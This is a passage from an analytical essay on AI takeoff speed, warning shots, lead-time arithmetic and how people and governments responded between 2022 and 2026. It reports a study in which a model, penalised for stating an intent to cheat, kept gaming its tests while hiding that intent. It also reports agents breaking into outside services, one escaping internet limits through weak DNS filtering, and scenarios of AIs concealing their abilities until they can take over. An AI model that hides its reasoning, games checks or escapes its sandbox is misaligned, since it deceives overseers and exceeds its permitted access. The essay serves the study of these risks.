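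Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. One of Anthropic's unreleased models stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, and so did Google's models. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about this but wanted more tests. Both a safe AI and one waiting for a better opportunity would stop at that point, though nothing reported about these models suggests that they were waiting.

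### Training that hides the signs

An AI can become harder to monitor without planning to. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check that reasoning for signs of trouble. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when training punishes those signs. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making a program quit before all the tests had run. A second model read the first model's reasoning, and the researchers penalised the first model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model went on cheating but learned to hide its intent, so anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen much less cheating than there was. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against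 putting strong pressure of this kind on models' written reasoning.

The training punished a model for admitting to something, and the model admitted to it less often. This happened without a jump in ability or an AI that understood its situation and chose to wait. A developer who responds to a visible warning by training the AI not to repeat it may accidentally get the same result, so that an early warning makes later ones less likely. Shah expected researchers to correct problems as they arose, but some corrections remove the evidence of a problem without fixing it.

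This was a deliberate experiment, and cheating on programming tasks is very different from a takeover. The researchers could still detect the hidden cheating by looking at what the model did, but that check would not expose an AI that did nothing wrong until it could take over.

### Warnings that people would recognise

Smooth progress may produce more warnings but make each one weaker. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis by supporters of a halt to AI development, lists conditions an event must meet to bring about an effective response, including that it be sudden, unexpected and blamed on AI. In a gradual takeoff, each incident is likely to be only slightly worse than the last. By autumn 2026, another break-in during a test was so unsurprising that Willison joked that Gemini had finally caught up with its competitors.

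Whether people treat an event as a warning may depend more on how much it disrupts ordinary life than on how sophisticated it is. The analysis compares two cyberattacks from before capable AI agents existed. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, which made little impression outside the security world. In 2021 an attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, reached its billing systems but not the pipeline's controls. The company stopped pumping anyway, and drivers queued for petrol. An AI quietly preparing a takeover might be far more dangerous than either attack without disrupting daily life.

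The analysis concludes that people should act now, because there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends deciding in advance how to respond to possible incidents, so that panic and self-interest have less influence when one happens. But people with a plan ready may be tempted to exaggerate weak evidence or even manufacture a warning, which the post says anyone doing this work should explicitly discourage. One commenter shared Hanson's worry that people who hear too many alarms will stop listening.

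Such plans would also have to include a response to evidence that involves no harm, such as a laboratory test in which a model conceals what it is doing. If Kokotajlo is right about patient AIs, such evidence may be the only warning before they are able to win.

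## How much time a smooth rise would leave

A warning is useful only if people have time to act on it. A jump in AI's abilities could leave too little time, but so could fast progress, late agreement or a slow response.

### Lead time and response time

A simple model illustrates this. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months. People agree that action is due when it reaches a level *C*, and the point of no return comes at a higher level *D*. Rising from *C* to *D* takes log₂(*D*/*C*) doublings, so

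lead time = *d* × log₂(*D*/*C*).

If *D* is 16 times *C*, the rise takes four doublings. The lead time is then 96 months if capability doubles every 24 months, 28 months if it doubles every 7, and 16 months if it doubles every 4. Progress is smooth in all three cases, but a response that takes three years would be ready in time only in the first case.

A jump from below *C* straight to *D* leaves no lead time at all. Neither does smooth progress if people agree only at *D*, since log₂ 1 is 0. There are also several ways to lose part of the time. With a doubling time of 7 months and a lead time of 28, any one of these would cut the lead time to 14:

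- Capability suddenly jumps fourfold somewhere between *C* and *D*.
- People agree only when capability reaches four times *C*.
- The point of no return comes at a quarter of *D*.
- Capability doubles every three and a half months instead of every seven.

Only the first of these is a discontinuity.

Progress may also speed up, particularly if AI helps to build better AI. Suppose the first doubling after *C* takes 7 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the last. Four doublings would then take 7 + 5.6 + 4.5 + 3.6, or about 21 months, and an endless series would take only 7/(1 − 0.8), or 35 months. Real progress would reach some limit first, but while this pattern held, people would have at most 35 months between *C* and *D*, however many doublings separated them.

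### How long responses take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its first bans applied the following February. After a postponement in 2026, its first duties for high-risk AI systems are due to apply in December 2027, about 80 months after the proposal. The table compares this period with the lead times in the model.

| Doubling time | Lead time if *D* is 16 times *C* | *D*/*C* needed for 80 months |
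|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 96 months | 10 |
| 7 months | 28 months | about 2,800 |
| 4 months | 16 months | about 1 million |

At the two faster rates, people would have to agree while AI was still thousands of times, or even a million times, below the dangerous level, when it would look least threatening.

The EU was not responding to an agreed danger from AGI, and it could have moved faster if it had thought the matter urgent. Some other responses have been much quicker. The United States issued rules on gene splicing two years after scientists called for a delay, and it passed its 1938 drug law within a year of the poisonings because a bill was already before Congress. In June 2026 it used existing export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. But the ozone treaty came 11 years after scientists agreed about the danger. A government with a bill or a legal power ready could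 therefore act within 16 months, but a new treaty would probably take longer.

Uncertainty about the levels makes speed matter more. Suppose a response takes 24 months, and *D* is equally likely to be 4, 16, 64 or 256 times *C*. If capability doubles every seven months, the possible lead times are 14, 28, 42 and 56 months, so the response has a 75% chance of coming in time. If capability doubles twice as fast, the lead times are 7, 14, 21 and 28 months, and the chance drops to 25%. Faster growth can therefore change the response claim from unlikely to likely without any jump in capability.

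A month during the rise may also be more useful than a month before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes this case, although its writers do not fully accept it. Safety researchers can learn more from very powerful systems than from weak ones, and governments often respond to what they see, then need time to draft, approve and carry out new rules. It might therefore be worth reaching AGI somewhat sooner to get a longer rise. One commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff.

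### What the model leaves out

People may respond to how fast AI is changing rather than to how capable it is. Capability that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold. If only a fivefold gain in one year would alarm people, the slower rise will never alarm them. A faster rise would leave less time but might make people agree earlier.

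The point of no return may also come before anything looks wrong. In Kokotajlo's mutiny case, it comes when AIs are able to win, and they may have hidden how close they are. Nobody could then read *D* off a graph of test scores. People could measure progress accurately and still not know where the end is, as with the unknown number of steps to AGI.

A response can also come in stages. If developers slowed down as soon as people agreed, so that each doubling took fourteen months instead of seven, the lead time would grow from 28 months to 56. This would give governments time for the slower work of writing laws and checking that rivals comply. A quick, temporary measure can therefore be valuable even if it does nothing by itself to make AI safe.

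### Jumps in past technologies

Katja Grace studied 37 technological trends for AI Impacts and found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean, and the atomic bomb, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. The study probably makes such jumps look more common than they are, because people had suggested many of the trends as likely examples of large jumps.

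The study is less reassuring about AI than it may seem, because it counted only jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is an increase of more than 100,000-fold. A sixteenfold jump, which would use up the whole lead time in the example, is worth only 28 months of progress. A jump in AI could therefore be disastrous and still be too small for the study to count.

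### How fast AI is improving

The length of software tasks that AI can complete is the best-known measure to put into the model. In January 2026 METR recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The length still doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days for models since 2023. The old set of tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so the estimate depends a good deal on which tasks METR includes. Four doublings take about 26 months at the long-run rate and 17 months at the recent one.

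The recent speed-up seems to have been fairly smooth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might bring very fast progress in 2025. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

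The pace is better established than the task lengths. The human times behind METR's measure are uncertain because some people fail the tasks and some times are only estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the recent rate AI improves by that factor in about five months, so an error that large would shift the date of a milestone only slightly.

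Equal multiples of task length may not be equal gains in ability, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady gain in ability can look like a burst of progress as AI passes through the easy stretch. Reaching "16 times *C*" could likewise require a small or a large gain in ability, depending on where *C* is.

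The measure has also started to run out of difficult tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR added this warning in May 2026, along with its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The trend is therefore least certain for the most capable models, where people most need to know whether it still holds.

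The Mythos result caused alarm, and Marcus gave several reasons for calm in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The graph people were sharing uses a 50% success threshold, which is too low for most work, and covers only software. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines many tests, Mythos was close to the earlier trend. Whether a model appears to break from the trend can therefore depend on the measure used.

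Results from real work are further from the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's trend with what AI companies had measured on their own research. He found that at 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If performance on real work improved at the recent rate of METR's trend, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 22 months. Naam thinks the delay is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

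But AI has improved at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By October the agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with Naam's finding, since an AI can succeed much more often than before and still fall short of 80%.

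Naam's evidence is a good reason to expect AI to transform ordinary work later than the METR trend suggests. It is weaker evidence about the timing of the point of no return, because an AI that succeeds at one hacking attempt in three could do a great deal of harm if it can keep trying.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the company had made progress that would have taken about two years at the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speedup.

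METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, warns that each round of such self-improvement leaves people less time to check a new model before using it to build another. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

The evidence has serious gaps. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR may have overestimated the change, because the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check and progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*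 (2026), arguing that the details might show other developers how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and noted METR's view that the pace could increase further by default.

Employees' own estimates are much higher but less informative. In informal polls, those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae notes that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes that part 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

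The scores could also reflect a jump instead of a speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos with no other change in pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue along a steeper line. dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and thinks there was a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. There are too few models to tell exactly how much of the change came from the jump and how much from the faster pace.

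By AI Impacts' measure, neither version is close to a discontinuity. A year at 1.9 times the old rate puts Anthropic about 11 months ahead of the old trend. But a similar speedup could greatly shorten lead time. If the length of tasks AI can complete began to grow 1.9 times as fast as METR's recent rate, four doublings would take nine months instead of 17. Nobody has shown that this speedup has happened, and Naam's figures suggest that reliability on real work is growing more slowly.

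The speed-up also surprised people who study AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. According to Infobae, Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, but METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Lead time in the model starts when people agree, so a company that keeps its best models private can shorten that time even if AI improves no faster.

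The lead time depends on whether the pace has settled at a new rate or is still increasing. Settling at twice the old rate would halve the lead time, while continued acceleration could cap it, as in the example with the shrinking doublings. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs its models for users. If AI cannot do some essential part of the research, that part will increasingly limit the pace.

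In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thinks it unlikely but realistically possible that people will pass the point of no return that year. He also warns against plans that work only if everything happens in 2027, because small errors in estimating how fast progress is accelerating lead to large errors in the predicted dates.

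### Smooth on a graph and abrupt in life

Much of Christiano and Yudkowsky's debate about takeoff in late 2021 was about what it would be like to live through smooth progress. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling in four years before it first doubled in one. At the time, output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing nearly 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. In his view, then, people would see several years of extraordinary growth before it became faster still. He reasoned that if people can build something transformative, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already have had large effects.

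Even a takeoff that is slow by this definition might leave only about four years between the start of obviously abnormal growth and the first one-year doubling. That is longer than the 28 months in the model but shorter than the EU's 80 months. A takeoff can also be fast by the same definition without any jump. If the growth rate quadruples each year, from 3% to 12%, 48% and then 192%, output rises by only about 76% in the four years before the 192% year, then almost triples in that year.

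Yudkowsky did not expect the economy to give that much warning. Regulation can delay useful products such as self-driving cars for years, but a dangerous AI would not wait for approval. An AI might also hide its abilities until it could win. World output could therefore stay close to its old trend until a catastrophe, even if the technology had been improving steadily.

He also argued that a smooth curve can feel abrupt to people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. Somebody publishes a minor paper about a better test score in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and all of society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Years later, researchers who have found the right measure can draw a graph on which both years look the same.

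Tripling every year means doubling about every seven and a half months, which is close to the long-run pace METR has measured. If people agreed to act when the AI reached 66 and the point of no return came at 200, they would have about a year. They would have 28 months if they agreed at 15, but the only evidence at that level would be the minor paper.

Some effects also begin only when an ability is nearly complete, as in Kokotajlo's mutiny. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing. It takes no hostile action because people would still catch it, but a slightly better AI that can hide everything does act. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which produced very little power an hour before it started up, even though it could almost sustain a chain reaction.

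Yudkowsky also expected a real discontinuity in ability, and his main example was human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build spaceships. Humans evolved from chimp-like ancestors in about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million years in which animals became more complex. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year.

Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release abilities that nothing had yet developed. He argued that AI companies deliberately look for useful abilities, so they would find most of them earlier. Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate, came away thinking the comparison with chimpanzees should not carry much weight.

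They also disagreed about self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought that research would not stay on its old schedule once an AI could speed up thinking a million times. Christiano replied that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. The evidence from 2026 fits Christiano's account rather well so far, because Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR estimates that progress has only roughly doubled in speed. Yet this gradual start has not given people much confidence that they have time.

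Christiano has become less confident of a slow takeoff. At the time of the debate, he put the chance of a fast one at about one in three. In 2026, someone who had just talked to him reported on LessWrong that he now thought a slow takeoff, by his own definition, was 40% likely. This report is second-hand, and a faster takeoff need not be discontinuous. By November, according to Mowshowitz, Christiano was saying publicly that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and was calling for a pause until alignment and security had improved. If he is right, governments would have to rely mainly on powers they already have, because even a quick new law could come too late.

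## How people and governments responded from 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Over the next four years AI improved quickly, mostly without large jumps, and the public could watch it happen. These years are therefore a partial test of how people respond when progress is fairly smooth.

### What each side expected

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky expects that in the last years before AGI, prestigious heads of major AI research groups will still be writing articles about the folly of fearing that AI will destroy all life on Earth. He expects them to call this fear a distraction from respectable concerns, such as loan-approval systems that absorb human biases. If there is a general panic, he thinks a Hollywood film will set it off and it will be about relatively trivial dangers.

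His critics made no forecast as detailed as this. But the LessWrong commenter who thought the argument needed a rapid takeoff described how opinion should change once AI's effects are obvious to everyone. Altman expected that releasing AI gradually would give governments time to regulate it.

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2017 | The gradualists |
|---|---|---|
| Do people still argue about how near AGI is? | Yes, until the end | Yes, but concern spreads |
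| Do eminent people dismiss the danger? | Yes, including heads of research groups | Less and less, as worry becomes respectable |
| What makes the public afraid? | Coincidence, such as a film | What AI visibly does |
| What do governments do? | Go on failing | Stop sleepwalking |

The first question hardly distinguishes the two views, so the other three matter more. Yudkowsky also allowed for some change, since he thought more respected scientists might come to share his concern.

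### A false start, then ChatGPT

In April 2022, just after Google announced the large language model PaLM, a LessWrong writer thought there was more than a 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, to switch to urgent campaigning among AI experts. By 10 April the writer had withdrawn the call and apologised for the rash post.

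Few of the critics thought it foolish to be afraid, although this looks like the embarrassment that Yudkowsky described. One, who knew some of the movement's leaders, said he could argue for a strategy if somebody had one, but the post contained no plan. Another expected that a successful alarm would lead governments to pass hasty, badly aimed bans in order to look busy. Even people who already took the danger seriously could not use an alarm without knowing how to respond to it.

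One commenter in the discussion warned that ordinary people might start protesting against AI. Another saw no reason to expect the public to turn against it within a couple of years, arguing that only about 10% were strongly opposed and that public opinion usually turns against a technology only after a big disaster.

According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Concern rose without a disaster, after people had had the chance to use ChatGPT and read about it. Gradualists had expected this kind of exposure to change people's minds.

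But the share then stopped rising. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025, although the length of tasks that AI could complete was growing severalfold each year. ChatGPT made existing abilities visible to everyone at once, but it was not a great leap in ability, since OpenAI had already been selling access to similar models for months. Public opinion can therefore shift suddenly without a jump in capability, then stay flat while capability keeps rising.

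Some experts also changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about its dangers. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed that. In March 2023, an open letter had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped.

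### Two statements

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, then tried to create the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thought would never exist. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the introduction, the center wrote that people could find it hard to voice such concerns, and that the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared them. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

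The statement worked to some extent. It made concern about extinction easier to voice, because researchers could now point out that the heads of the leading laboratories had signed it. But it established as common knowledge only that many eminent people took the risk seriously. It gave no date for AGI and recommended no particular action, and there was still no agreed signal to act. The companies whose heads had signed went on building more powerful models.

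The dismissals Yudkowsky had predicted also came. In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". The same month, Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which is very close to the complaint about distraction in the 2017 essay.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter asking for a pause, published a much more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

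The concern had spread well beyond AI researchers and across party lines. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed in 2023, did not sign this time. The first statement, that AI might cause extinction, had required almost nothing of them, while the second called for them to give up their main project.

### Concern and priority

By September 2026, after a summer of news about AI models breaking into other companies' computers, polls found that most Americans were worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported another poll, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten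 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

It takes little to answer yes to the question about survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be concerned that AI "could potentially" cause it. Much of this concern was also older than the break-ins, because in May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll had already found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. (The questions differed, so the rise from 61% to 73% may not be real.)

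People also worried about different things. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In the poll that Labow describes, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Respondents could call both very important, so their answers don't show which they would prioritize.

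Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Even when millions of people worry about a danger, few may act on it. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

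The public supports fairly strong measures when pollsters ask about them. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted AI companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

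CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. But stopping completely sounds permanent, unlike stopping until AI is safe. Most CBS respondents also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Many Americans therefore seem to want AI to slow down and their country to stay ahead, and their government could be sure of achieving both only through an agreement with China. Neither main American party had much of an advantage on the issue. According to Labow, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

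In surveys that Pew carried out in 2024 and published in April 2025, AI experts were less worried than the public, with 15% of experts and 51% of the public more concerned than excited about AI. But similar shares of both groups, 56% of experts and 58% of the public, worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much.

People inside the leading laboratories had become more worried by November 2026. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios report based on interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said the companies' next models were better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control in internal tests, and that some might never reach the public. This fits Yudkowsky's view that outsiders lag behind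 the people who know most.

Polls of people's own opinions don't measure what they believe others think, which also matters for common knowledge. But publishing a majority opinion helps to create common knowledge. Anyone who reads that 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival has less reason to fear being the only one, so simple pluralistic ignorance can't explain as much as it could in 2017.

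### Washington changes direction

Governments moved quickly after ChatGPT's release. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The next month 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

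American policy then reversed when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A few weeks later, his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. AI had kept improving throughout, but an election influenced policy more than this visible progress did.

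The Trump administration took a larger role in 2026. In June, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

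The export-control order bound a developer and shows that a government can act within days if it already has the legal power. But export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, and the government could use them without any agreement that AGI was near or might escape human control. In November The Information reported that the government was refusing to release information about its testing framework, and a threshold that only officials know about can't work as a fire alarm, though it may be useful.

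On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of oversight that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

- controls on what models can do and whether they are aligned, including checks that they don't hack other systems
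- an internal team to make sure that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the others

The accord was partly a response to loss of control, after the recent break-ins, and also covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Trump called it "morally binding". But it created no legal duties, and the leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

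*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility. The accord still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it agreed in November to let four outside organisations assess its safety work.

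Basu also describes the leaked prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering. In it, the company set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither the company nor anyone who read the prospectus could claim to be unaware of the danger, yet its purpose was to attract investment.

A court may eventually impose something stronger. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The suit addresses a danger much closer to the one Yudkowsky had in mind than an export rule does, but it had only just begun.

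### OpenAI stops training, twice

After its models broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, remained on hold afterwards. OpenAI announced that its Astra models might have a "critical level of cyber capability" and so now needed its strictest security. It added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

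Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. The agent's task was to find information, and it first tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then exploited poor filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

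OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones. It still stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports, and decided never to restart the run in which the incident had happened. It resumed training its advanced models on 1 October, after 11 days, with internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

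The September pause is much like what gradualists such as Shah had hoped for. A small failure that apparently harmed nobody led a company to stop its most valuable work and fix the problem, even though it was racing competitors. No government had to order the pause, and people did not first have to agree that AGI was near.

The pause applied only to OpenAI, however, and OpenAI decided when it would end. The company had been slower to act on warnings than on incidents. Basu cites a New York Times report that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Gradual progress helped by producing failures small enough to survive, but the people who predicted them had not persuaded the company by argument alone.

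By then the leaders of the two companies were openly asking for a slower pace. According to Qianlong, Amodei had called for one, and Altman and others supported him. In November Pachocki asked for an industry-wide limit on development and supported the idea by publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the score, where lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for recent models. But other laboratories use different training data, so their scores may be hard to compare, and the measure may miss abilities that models gain later in training.

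On 30 November OpenAI went further and argued that it would be better not to build superintelligence than to risk losing control of humanity's future, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports. Such a statement from a leading AI company would have been extraordinary in 2017. Yet OpenAI had released two new models less than two weeks earlier, and neither it nor Anthropic had announced a general halt. They took more limited steps, according to Exame. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it worked to meet its own safety criteria, and Anthropic delayed one stage of training. Both companies were asking for a common limit but had not yet agreed to one.

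### Calls for international rules

Three international appeals followed in November. On the 9th, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

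The United States and China had both signed the Bletchley declaration three years earlier, when AI was much weaker. It required little beyond recognising the danger and continuing to talk, so the comparison isn't exact. But if governments moved closer to agreement as the evidence grew, one would expect more of them to sign over time.

On 23 November the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. He can't require any country to do this, and his request covered the risks of AI in general, not only those of AGI, but it does show a sense of urgency. If Christiano is right that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, the framework could arrive too late even if every country met the deadline.

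A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to describing the danger that concerns Yudkowsky. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but no country is bound by it yet. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, which could delay the law if other countries are slow to agree.

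### How the predictions did

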